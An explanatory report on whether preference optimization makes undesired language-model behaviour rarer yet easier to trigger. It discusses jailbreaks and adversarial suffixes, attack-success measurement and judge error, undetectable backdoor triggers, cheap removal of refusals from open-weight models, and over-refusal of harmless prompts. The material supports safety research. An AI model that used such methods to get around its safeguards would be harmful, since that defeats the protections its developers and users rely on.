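# Does preference optimization make undesired behaviors more brittle or easier to reach?

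## What preference optimization is and why undesired behavior remains

Preference optimization is a stage in training language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Trainers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, record which one people preferred, and adjust the model to make responses like the preferred one more likely and responses like the other less likely. Developers use it to make models more helpful and to suppress unwanted behavior, such as insults or instructions for crimes. This behavior becomes rare after the training, but its probability usually stays above zero. The question is whether the training makes the remaining behavior harder or easier to bring out on purpose.

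How rarely a behavior occurs is separate from how hard it is to elicit. A behavior could occur once in a million ordinary conversations, yet occur every time someone adds the right sentence to the prompt. Every attempt to make another behavior more common could fail, even if it occurs once in a thousand conversations.

Both quantities matter in practice. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that a model may respond safely throughout a small test but reveal dangerous information once it processes billions of requests. A behavior that occurs once in a million requests would appear about a thousand times in a billion. Rates that low are hard to measure with tests. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's simulation of real use loses resolution when events become rare enough. A person who wants the behavior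 can also search for a prompt that produces it. If preference optimization lowers the everyday rate but shortens that search, it helps both ordinary users and attackers.

### Language models as probability distributions

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters, and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The probability of a longer passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a model gives "I" a probability of 0.5 as the first token of its reply, and "cannot" a probability of 0.8 after "I", then the reply begins with "I cannot" with probability 0.4. These probabilities all depend on the prompt, which is the text that comes before the reply. The probability that a model insults someone therefore varies with the prompt, and a behavior can be very rare on most prompts and nearly certain on a few.

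Log-odds are a convenient scale for small probabilities. The odds between two responses are the ratio of their probabilities, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Suppose a model refuses a request with probability 0.99 and complies with probability 0.01. The odds of refusal are 99 to 1, and the log-odds are about 4.6. If further training raises the probability of refusal to 0.9999, that probability increases by less than one percentage point, but the log-odds double to about 9.2.

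Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ it is

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

the average, over outcomes drawn from $P$, of the log ratio between the two probabilities. Take a model that refused half the time before training ($Q$) and refuses 90% of the time afterwards ($P$). The divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.5)$, about 0.37 nats, a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives 0.51, so the order matters.

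### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a prompt asking for the capital of France, which a base model might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

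Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to reply to prompts by imitating example responses. The objective is still next-token prediction. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model and the template for much later work, was trained on about 10,000 examples at this stage by Lambert's account, and Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, on about a million. For safety, the example responses can be refusals. *SafeEvo* (2026), a study of safety training in three open models, used refusals for SFT and pairs of safer and less safe responses for preference training.

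Preference optimization usually follows SFT, and its methods use the comparisons differently. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate reward model on the comparisons to score any response by how much people would like it. The language model then writes new responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model toward the responses that scored well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model and trains the language model directly on a fixed set of prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) uses the same kind of pairs, but it trains the model to imitate the chosen response while penalizing the rejected one, so it can start from a base model without a separate SFT stage.

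RLHF and DPO also use a KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point. The penalty's strength, λ, controls how far the model can move toward preferred responses. The formulas determine what happens to rare responses. Lambert stresses that SFT only gives a model examples to copy, while preference training also shows it what to avoid.

In 2026, preference optimization is one part of a longer training process. Lambert describes recipes with many rounds of training, large amounts of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and final steps that merge several specialist models into one. Most published experiments on this report's question apply one round of one method to a model of around eight billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers). These experiments isolate the effect of preference optimization well, but they are weaker evidence about a finished commercial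 model.

### Why training does not erase the behavior

Models first learn undesired behavior from their pretraining text. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, start from the fact that web text contains enough false claims, insults and prejudice for a model that predicts it well to reproduce them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, measured how much of the pretraining text's influence remains after later training. They pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on text that differed only in what it contained about AI systems, gave them all identical SFT and DPO, and then asked them to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless conduct, the model with ordinary pretraining text chose the misaligned action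 34% of the time on one set of questions, compared with 9% for a model whose pretraining text included extra documents about well-behaved AIs. However, the relation between pretraining text and later behavior is not simple, since a model given extra documents about *badly* behaved AIs also behaved better than the ordinary model after SFT and DPO.

Filtering undesired content out of the pretraining text seems to work only for some things. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that removing text related to biological threats gave durable protection against that knowledge, but that filtering did not give the same protection against toxicity or attempts to comply with harmful requests. The suggested reason is that precise technical facts come from a small subset of documents. A model presumably doesn't need such specific material to give a rude or compliant answer, because it can assemble one from ordinary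 language.

The later training also covers only some prompts. Of the 270,000 preference pairs that Tice and colleagues used, 26,000 concerned safety. These dealt largely with misuse and toxicity, while the test scenarios were about things like deception and power-seeking. That mismatch probably explains part of the persistence they found. Gaps in coverage can be large. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, refused about 9% of harmful political requests before any training aimed at them and about 85% afterwards. But its refusals of harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous also rose, from 2% to 74%. A developer who wants a usable product therefore has reason to stop well before closing every gap.

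It is uncertain how far safety training generalizes beyond its own examples. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) repeats Wei and colleagues' diagnosis of "mismatched generalization", in which a model's general abilities carry over to unfamiliar prompts because they come from vast and varied data, while its safety training uses far less data and may not carry over as far. Refusals are also unusually uniform. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes the typical refusal as a fixed apology followed by a statement of inability, which depends little on the prompt beyond a coarse signal that it is harmful. In its experiments, training on a fixed refusal resembled teaching the model to produce the same sentence for any input. The study concludes that later fine-tuning can easily overwrite such a response, but fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so this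 does not establish what a prompt can do.

Studies of model internals suggest that a model can produce an undesired behavior less often while keeping the internal features that promote it. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) summarizes earlier work by Lee and colleagues, who found that DPO against toxic language left the vectors that promote such language in place and added distributed changes that bypass them. Building on this finding, Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) present a method that tries to erase the features in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*. On GPT-2 small, it reduced the average toxicity score on the unwanted examples to about 0.10, compared with 0.15 for DPO. They tested Gemma 2B and two versions of GPT-2, all small by current standards, so the result applies to large chatbots only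 by analogy.

There is finally a mathematical reason. The last step of a language model turns a score for each token into a probability by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum. The exponential of a finite number is never zero, and a finite amount of training leaves the scores finite. A token that scores 20 below the leading one still has about two billionths of its probability. (Some products discard the least likely tokens when they generate text, which does create true zeros.)

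This argument alone proves very little, because it applies equally to every string of gibberish. The undesired behavior that remains has to be likely enough to matter, and in some cases its probability is high enough to measure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, samples harmful responses from that version, and reweights them to estimate how likely the original model was to produce them. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 for a single prompt.

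### Harmful requests, adversarial prompts and attack success rates

Most of the evidence concerns one kind of undesired behavior, compliance with harmful requests. These are requests the developer wants the model to refuse, such as one for help building a phishing website. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) put 200 harmful requests directly to three base models and to their instruct versions, which are trained to follow instructions. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B refused 47.5% of them and the instruct version refused 96%. For Ministral-3-8B, the figures were 29.5% and 85.5%. Qwen3.5-9B refused 97.5% even as a base model, possibly because its pretraining data included safety examples. Comparing base and instruct versions does not isolate the effect of preference optimization, because a recent base model may have had some safety training and the instruct version has also had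 SFT.

An adversarial prompt is written or altered to make a model do what it would otherwise refuse. Some disguise the request, for instance as role play. Others leave the request unchanged and add text after it, called an adversarial suffix. A computer search may choose the suffix token by token, and the suffix can look like nonsense.

The success of such prompts is usually measured by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests with which the model complies under a given test. With thousands of responses to assess, an automated judge, often another language model, nearly always decides what counts as compliance. The criterion it uses can change the result greatly. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), Google's first Gemma model failed to refuse in 59.4% of cases, but only 21.3% of its responses were both non-refusals and harmful. Either figure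 could be reported as the ASR, and an earlier version of that study reported the higher one.

Even with an agreed criterion, judges make mistakes, and they may make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example in which two systems each comply half the time and a judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The expected ASR is 60% for one system, where the judge catches 90% of the harmful responses and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones, and 46% for the other, where those rates are 76% and 16%. A judge's errors could easily differ in this way between a base model that rambles and a tuned model that answers in neat paragraphs, so using one judge for both does not guarantee a fair comparison.

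*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked four automated judges against 6,642 human labels and found that on average they did little better than chance. Llama-3.1-8B's replies to unaltered requests were among the hardest to classify, and one judge classified only 45% of them correctly. The judges would do better in ordinary use, because the researchers labeled only responses that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which excluded the plain refusals that any judge gets right. But close comparisons between training methods depend on these borderline responses, so small differences in ASR deserve little weight.

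### The conjecture and its rival

Wolf and colleagues conjectured that RLHF, while making undesired behaviors rarer, may also make them easier to elicit with an adversarial prompt. They suggested that the training may make undesired text easier to distinguish from desired text, so that each sentence of an adversarial prompt has a larger effect on the model's behavior. Their argument rests on a theorem relating prompt length to the model's probabilities.

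The rival view is that preference training makes the behavior harder to obtain, with or without an adversarial prompt. This is the more natural expectation, and the most straightforward data support it. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) trained three base models with SFT and, separately, with ORPO, then tested all versions on harmful requests, some direct and some in one of six standard disguises. For Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate was 65.5% in the base model, 34.3% after SFT and 1.2% after ORPO. On a second set of 2,000 adversarial prompts, the rates were 55.5%, 47.8% and 21.8%. The other two models showed the same order on both sets.

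Part of ORPO's advantage over SFT may come from the data, since ORPO trained on a different selection of prompts. The judge was Llama Guard 3, one of the four in the *Coin Flip* audit, but judge error is unlikely to explain a fall from 65.5% to 1.2%. A more serious limit here is that the researchers took their prompts from existing collections and gave the same ones to every model. The results show that ORPO protects well against those prompts, but they don't test the conjecture, which is about the shortest prompt that would work on each model if someone wrote it for that model.

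## What it means for a behavior to be brittle or reachable

"Brittle" has two nearly opposite meanings in this subject. An undesired behavior is brittle if a small change of prompt or context stops it, which is good for developers. A brittle safeguard is a problem for them, because a small change of prompt, context or internal state defeats it. Wolf and colleagues use the second meaning when they call current alignment methods "dangerously brittle", citing short prompts that trigger social biases.

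A safeguard can be brittle even when the undesired behavior is not. Suppose a model refuses a request until the user adds a sentence giving a reason, in almost any wording, and then complies for the rest of the conversation. One sentence defeats the safeguard, but no small change stops the behavior afterwards. Another model might comply only with one exact wording of the sentence, so that changing a single letter restores the refusal. In that case both the safeguard and the behavior are brittle, and the developer can prevent the behavior by slightly rewording every prompt before the model receives it. Rewording would not help with the first model, which accepts almost any wording.

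In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) take their definition of "reachable" from control theory, the branch of engineering about steering systems toward a desired state. An output is reachable from a given text if some added prompt makes the model produce it, and reachable within $k$ tokens if a prompt of at most $k$ tokens is enough. They assume that the model always picks its most likely next token, so a prompt either works or fails. Chatbots usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can work on one attempt and fail on the next. Jones and colleagues therefore give each prompt $x$ an elicitation probability $p(x)$, the probability that a reply to it shows the behavior. Any comparison needs a cutoff, so below, a trigger is a prompt for which $p(x)$ is at least one half, though that value is arbitrary.

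### Six measures

Frequency is how often the behavior occurs in everyday use. It is the average of $p(x)$ over ordinary prompts, meaning those written without trying to elicit the behavior.

The shortest trigger is the length, in tokens, of the shortest prompt that makes the behavior likely. Wolf and colleagues' conjecture concerns this quantity.

Search effort is the number of attempts, hours or dollars someone needs to obtain the behavior. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 98% over 392 attempts.

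The share of prompts is the fraction of some stated collection of prompts that are triggers. It can differ from frequency even when the collection contains only ordinary prompts. Suppose one model has $p(x)=0.01$ for every prompt, and another has $p(x)=1$ for one prompt in a hundred and zero for the rest. Both misbehave in 1% of conversations, but the share of triggers is zero for the first model and 1% for the second. Repeating a question eventually works on the first model, while the second requires a change of question. Jones and colleagues found a mild version of the uniform case in practice, in which the risk that at least one of many prompts produces a harmful answer can be high even when no single prompt has a high elicitation probability.

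Persistence is how long the behavior continues after it starts, through further replies, changes of wording or a request to stop. A behavior with low persistence is brittle. Persistence gets little attention in the theory. For example, Wolf and colleagues' result guarantees misbehavior only in the next sentence the model writes.

The last measure is the smallest internal edit, meaning the smallest change to a model's weights or activations that makes the behavior likely on ordinary prompts. It matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the safeguards of leading systems. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that basic techniques can cheaply remove trained refusals from open-weight models.

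Most published work reports much less than this. In *SoK*, a review of research on adversarial prompts, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys, 20 of which judged attacks by success rate alone. When they added other measures, such as consistency across prompts and the amount of computing required, the results often contradicted what they would have concluded from success rates.

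There is also direct evidence from a real model that an output's rarity can be a poor guide to how long a prompt it takes to produce it. Bhargava and colleagues took passages from Wikipedia and chose target next tokens that ranged from the most likely to the least likely. They then searched for a prompt of up to ten tokens that would make the target the most likely next token when placed before the passage. For Falcon-7B, an open model from 2023, the search succeeded for 46% of the targets. Among these, the number of prompt tokens needed had almost no relation to how likely the target had been beforehand. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with a prompt of four tokens or fewer.

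But less likely tokens do seem harder to reach at all, since the search succeeded at least 89% of the time when the targets came from the 75 most likely tokens. A single token is also far simpler than a behavior such as giving dangerous instructions, which takes many tokens and can be done in many ways. Still, the experiment shows that we can't infer the length of a behavior's shortest trigger from how often the behavior occurs.

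### Four invented models

Four extreme hypothetical models make the differences easier to see. The one-percent model misbehaves in 1% of its replies, whatever the prompt. The secret-phrase model misbehaves once in a million replies, but always does so after one particular five-token phrase. The long-prompt model never misbehaves on prompts under 2,000 tokens, but half of the longer prompts that people write to make it misbehave work every time. The internal-edit model refuses every prompt unless someone makes one small change to its activations. The table gives the remaining details, which are assumed.

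| Measure | One-percent model | Secret-phrase model | Long-prompt model | Internal-edit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency on ordinary prompts | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Shortest trigger | none exists | 5 tokens | 2,000 tokens | none exists |
| Attempts for an even chance, without knowing the phrase or making the edit | 69 | about 690,000 | 1 | no practical number |
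| Share of long, purpose-written prompts that are triggers | 0 | about 0 | one half | 0 |
| Persistence | none | one reply | rest of the conversation | until someone reverses the edit |
| Internal edit needed | large | large | large | one small edit |

The secret-phrase model has by far the shortest trigger, but each of the other models looks worst on at least one measure that the secret-phrase model does well on. A single measure can also give two rankings if its unit is unclear. The long-prompt model is the easiest to exploit if we count attempts, but the one-percent model is easier if we count the text sent, since 69 repetitions of a 20-token question come to 1,380 tokens.

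Suppose that preference optimization turned the one-percent model into the secret-phrase model. The behavior would become 10,000 times rarer but would gain a trigger. This is an exaggerated version of Wolf and colleagues' conjecture. Whether the behavior has become more reachable depends on the user. An ordinary user, who asks once and isn't trying to get around a refusal, would see it far less often. A patient user, who repeats questions and writes long prompts but sees only the replies, would need about 690,000 attempts instead of 69, while someone who knew the phrase would need only one.

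A patient user who has almost no chance of getting the undesired behavior from the secret-phrase model can get it from the long-prompt model in an afternoon, even though the long-prompt model's shortest trigger is 400 times longer.

An optimizer with access to the weights is another kind of adversary. It can compute how each token of a prompt affects the model's output, and it may be able to edit the model as well. Xu and colleagues distinguish black-box attackers, who have only a model's inputs and outputs, from white-box attackers, who also have its parameters and internal calculations. Their white-box attackers use this access to write better prompts but cannot fine-tune the model. The internal-edit model would pass a white-box test under those rules, even though anyone allowed to change its activations could trigger the behavior immediately. A description of an adversary with access to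 the weights is therefore incomplete unless it includes what the adversary may do with them.

Chouldechova and colleagues propose a general form for such a description, which specifies what counts as success, which requests the adversary cares about, and the conditions of the attempt, including resources and information. They add that two studies must also combine attempts in the same way for their success rates to be comparable. One earlier study reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival on the same model. For its own method, the study counted a request as a success if the best of 392 replies was harmful, while the rival's rate came from a single reply per request, so the two figures do not show which method works better.

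The same problem can hide a real change. Chouldechova and colleagues varied how randomly a model chose its tokens. The average success rate of a single attempt stayed near 20% over most settings, while the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose with the randomness. Success became less likely on many requests, but on others it went from practically impossible to slightly possible, and even a small chance per attempt adds up over many attempts. If preference optimization redistributed probability in a similar way, a single-attempt test could miss it.

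### Existence and findability

The fact that the secret phrase exists is little evidence that anyone could find it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{25}$ possible five-token phrases, and a computer testing a million per second would need about 300 billion years to try them all. A user who didn't know the phrase would have a better chance of producing the behavior by repeating an ordinary question 690,000 times.

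In practice, a phrase that is close to a trigger usually has some effect, which can guide a search toward the trigger itself. But a trigger can be built so that near misses have no effect. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or reject. A dishonest trainer adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. When an input carries a valid signature, the check overrides the classifier's answer. The key holder can sign any input by altering it slightly, so every input has a trigger close by. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can find any of these triggers in a reasonable time, even with a full description of the classifier.

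The proof shows that short triggers can exist everywhere in a model while every feasible search for them fails. It concerns deliberate sabotage, and it is not evidence that preference optimization leaves such triggers behind. The construction does not hide the signature check, so someone with the weights could presumably find it and force it on. A model that is nearly impossible to trigger by searching for prompts can therefore still be easy to trigger by editing.

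Wolf and colleagues call a model "prompt-misalignable" if, for any margin however small, there is a prompt that brings its average behavior score to within that margin of a chosen bad score, or below it. This definition requires only that the prompt exist, not that a person or a computer could find it. Their proof also shows how to construct the prompt by sampling text from the model's undesired component, and a further theorem shows that most sufficiently long samples work. But they acknowledge that nobody has access to this component in a real application. In their experiments they replaced it with a copy of the model that they had fine-tuned to misbehave, and text from that copy worked as a trigger. This is decent evidence that an adversary who can train such a copy can find these prompts.

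Measurements of real systems mostly assess how easily undesired behaviors can be found. AISI reports finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across a range of harmful requests, for every system it has tested. Judged only by whether a jailbreak exists, these systems are equally unsafe, but the effort required differed greatly. For two systems released six months apart, an expert needed ten minutes to break one system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to break the other's. The faster attack used a publicly known weakness, while the slower one required a new method.

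In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit research group FAR.AI measures the effort in dollars, estimating how much an attacker using its toolkit would spend to find a method that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area. In July 2026 the estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5. FAR.AI found no such method for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and put the cost above $14,000. These figures assume a low-effort attacker, and for some models expertise increased the number of successful methods about tenfold. Both organizations tested whole products, which can include filters and monitors alongside the trained model, so the differences between systems can't be attributed to preference optimization.

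Findability can also change without any change to the model. If someone publishes the secret phrase, anybody can exploit a model that no user could exploit before, though the developer can then block the phrase. The long-prompt model has no secret phrase to leak and no single phrase to block, but ordinary testing would reveal its weakness before release. Goldwasser and colleagues show that how hard a trigger is to find doesn't determine how hard it is to copy. In their signature construction, seeing many triggered inputs does not help anyone make a new one, while in another of their constructions, one example is enough to trigger any input.

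A search can miss triggers that exist, so the shortest trigger it finds is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest one, and a failed search doesn't prove that none exists. Jones and colleagues add that searching by optimization can turn up cases too rare ever to occur in use, and can miss real ones by searching the wrong kind of prompt or stopping at a poor solution. Proofs that no trigger exists are scarce. Bhargava and colleagues have one for a single self-attention layer, the component that passes information between tokens, but a language model stacks dozens of these. If the shortest trigger found is longer after preference optimization than before, the shortest one that exists may also be longer, or the training may only have made it harder to find.

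### Which evidence bears on which measure

The formulas for preference optimization describe how it changes the probability of a response to a given prompt, so they concern how frequently a behavior occurs. Wolf and colleagues' theorem gives a prompt length that is sufficient for misbehavior, which is an upper limit on the length of the shortest trigger. The theorem applies only if a model responds to prompts roughly as a mixture of desired and undesired components would, so tests of that assumption are also relevant to the length of the shortest trigger.

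Experiments on the first tokens of a reply test persistence, or whether a model that has begun to comply continues. Studies of refusal directions measure the internal edit. Adversarial suffixes show the shortest trigger that a particular search found, and the number of repeated attempts measures one form of search effort.

Studies that compare one model at several stages of training usually test the same prompts at every stage and report a success rate. With one reply per prompt, that rate estimates the average of $p(x)$ over those prompts. It approximates the share of prompts that are triggers only if most prompts either nearly always work or nearly always fail. Nguyen and colleagues found a large fall in attack success after ORPO using this kind of comparison, so their result applies to an adversary who reuses known prompts.

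## What preference optimization does to rare responses

RLHF and DPO have the same objective, which is high reward without moving far from the starting model. The ideal solution has a simple formula, which we can use to work out how the probability of a rare response changes on any one prompt.

### The ideal solution

Let $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the starting model, usually an SFT model, gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $\pi(y\mid x)$ be the trained model's probability. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward, training looks for the $\pi$ that maximizes

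$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\lambda\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

averaged over the training prompts. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, explain that the penalty keeps the model within the range where the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing to a single high-reward answer.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) has a short proof of the solution. Fix one prompt and treat the probability of each response as a separate variable, with the constraint that they add up to one. At the maximum, a tiny increase in $\pi(y)$ must bring the same benefit for every $y$, because otherwise moving probability from one response to another would still help. That benefit is $r(y)-\lambda\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+1\right)$. Setting it equal to a constant and solving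 for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda},$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The new probability is the old one times an exponential of the reward.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that any response possible before training keeps some probability even in the ideal solution, however low its reward.

When we compare two responses $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt, $Z$ cancels:

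$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\ln\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}+\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\lambda}.$$

Training adds the reward gap between two responses, divided by λ, to their log-odds. The size of this change doesn't depend on how rare either response was before training. If two bad responses have the same reward, training reduces their odds relative to a good response by the same factor, even if one started with a probability of one in ten and the other with one in a million.

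### How DPO reaches the same solution

RLHF estimates the rewards from comparisons. It usually uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer $a$ to $b$ with probability $\sigma(r(a)-r(b))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Under this model, people choose the higher-reward response 88% of the time when the reward gap is 2, and 99.3% of the time when it is 5.

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula for the ideal solution also works backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

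$$r(x,y)=\lambda\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\lambda\ln Z(x).$$

A model's own probabilities therefore determine the rewards for which it would be ideal, up to a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which depends only on differences. DPO can then fit the language model directly to the comparisons by minimizing

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\sigma\!\left(\lambda\ln\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\lambda\ln\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right],$$

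where $y^+$ is the chosen response and $y^-$ the rejected one. The quantity inside $\sigma$ measures how far training has raised the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

The minimum of this loss is the ideal solution above if the language model is flexible enough and there are unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model. But real datasets usually have one label per pair. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as the gap widens, so λ alone doesn't determine where training stops. Lambert describes two variants, cDPO and IPO, that address this overfitting. The formula doesn't describe ORPO, which doesn't use a starting model for comparison.

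### An example with three responses

Suppose a model has three possible responses to a prompt: a good one with probability 0.80 and reward 0, a blatantly bad one with probability 0.15 and reward −5, and a disguised bad one, whose harm is easy to overlook, with probability 0.05 and reward −2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would choose the disguised response over the good one in 12% of comparisons, and the blatant one over the good one in fewer than 1%.

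With λ = 1, we multiply the three probabilities by $1$, $e^{-5}$ and $e^{-2}$, which gives 0.80, 0.0010 and 0.0068, and then divide each result by their sum. The table also shows results for a stronger and a weaker penalty.

| | Before training | λ = 2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good response | 80% | 96.3% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| Blatant bad response | 15% | 1.5% | 0.13% | 0.001% |
| Disguised bad response | 5% | 2.2% | 0.84% | 0.11% |
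| Both bad responses together | 20% | 3.7% | 0.96% | 0.12% |
| Disguised share of the bad responses | 25% | 60% | 87% | 99% |

At λ = 1, bad responses fall from 20% to about 1% of all responses, while the disguised kind grows from a quarter of bad responses to 87%. The remaining failures are therefore much more insidious on the whole, but disguised responses are six times rarer than before. They are also harder to obtain by repeating the prompt, since an even chance of getting one now takes 83 attempts, up from 14.

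It can distort a test, though. If the judge recognized only the blatant response, the test would show a 120-fold improvement, when bad responses as a whole had become about 21 times rarer.

The change in the mix comes entirely from the unequal penalties. If both bad responses had a reward of −4, their total would fall to about 0.5% and the disguised share would stay at 25%. A smaller λ magnifies the effect of any difference in reward. GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* that under common settings, such as a weak KL penalty, the ideal distribution is itself concentrated, so a better training algorithm would not restore the lost variety.

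### Moving the switch and making it steeper

Wolf and colleagues' conjecture is about the effect of lengthening an adversarial prompt. If a model has only two possible responses, one good and one bad, and the log-odds of the bad one start at −4 and rise by 0.5 with each sentence of the prompt, they reach zero after eight sentences. (The starting value depends on the residual weight in their theorem, and the increase per sentence depends on the distinguishability.) At this crossover the two responses are equally likely, so an eight-sentence prompt is the shortest trigger.

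Training can change this line in two ways. With λ = 1, a reward gap of 3 in favor of the good response subtracts 3 from the log-odds at every length. The line becomes $-7+0.5n$, where $n$ is the number of sentences, and the crossover moves from 8 to 14 sentences. Pure sharpening multiplies the log-odds. Doubling them gives $-8+n$, which still crosses zero at 8 sentences but rises twice as fast.

| Sentences in the prompt | Before training | After a reward gap of 3 | After doubling the log-odds |
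|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.09% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 12% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| 8 | 50% | 4.7% | 50% |
| 12 | 88% | 27% | 98% |
| 16 | 98% | 73% | 99.97% |

The sharpened model is the least likely of the three to misbehave on the bare prompt, but the most likely after 12 sentences. The probability of the bad response also rises more abruptly, taking about nine sentences to climb from 10% to 90% in the original model and about half as many after sharpening. A developer who tests only short prompts would see a large improvement, even though sharpening would make the model no safer against an adversary with an eight-sentence prompt.

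Lowering a model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks tokens, multiplies the log-odds between tokens in this way. Reinforcement learning can have a related effect. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) analyzes a simplified version of training on problems with checkable answers, with no KL penalty. If several correct solutions earn the same reward, the one that starts out most likely eventually takes all the probability. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy would keep the solutions in their original proportions. The result covers only competing correct answers, so it shows that training can exaggerate existing differences without a reward gap, but not that this happens between refusal and compliance.

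Neither effect makes the trigger shorter. The log-odds are zero at the old crossover, so multiplying them by any factor leaves them at zero. Adding a reward gap in favor of the good response makes them negative there, which moves the crossover to a longer prompt. This remains true if the gap varies with the prompt, as long as the reward favors the good response at every length up to the old crossover. In this example, preference optimization can shorten the trigger only if the reward favors the bad response on some of those prompts or the trained model differs from the ideal solution on them, so the conjecture depends on such failures in training.

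### Prompts and responses that training misses

Preference optimization computes its objective, including the KL penalty, only on the training prompts, which probably don't include adversarial prompts. Its effect on adversarial prompts therefore depends on how well the training generalizes.

Weak generalization can resemble sharpening. Suppose that training subtracts 3 from the log-odds on the bare prompt, as before, but that this effect fades steadily and vanishes by the eighth sentence. The log-odds now rise from −7 to 0 over eight sentences, a slope of 0.875 instead of 0.5. Each sentence of the adversarial prompt has 75% more effect than before training, the kind of change Wolf and colleagues suggested. But the crossover is still at eight sentences, because the log-odds start lower. Training would shorten the trigger only if it made the bad response more likely on some prompt of fewer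 than eight sentences.

RLHF also has trouble with rare responses on the training prompts themselves, because the reward model can score only what the language model generates. In a training run that generates 100,000 responses, one with a probability of one in a million will probably never appear. The formula would penalize it fully, but in practice its probability changes only as a side effect of training on other responses.

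The model may also be unable to represent the ideal distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this with a tiny model that predicts each token from only the previous one. With a weak penalty (λ = 0.02), training made 99.6% of the model's outputs valid but concentrated them on very few possibilities. Its distance from the ideal distribution was 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, although another model of the same type came within 0.36. These numbers don't carry over to large language models, which are far more flexible, but the experiment shows that a weak penalty can push a limited model further from the ideal than it needs to be.

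### Likelihood displacement

DPO can make undesired responses more likely even on its own training prompts. Its loss depends only on how likely the chosen response is relative to the rejected one, so the loss can fall while both become less likely. Suppose a model answers a harmful request with refusal A 50% of the time, with refusal B 40% of the time, and by complying 10% of the time. Training on a pair that prefers A to B could change these probabilities to 30%, 3% and 67%. The odds of A over B have risen from 1.25 to 10, so the loss is lower, yet the model now usually complies. The loss doesn't penalize this because neither response in the pair is a compliant one.

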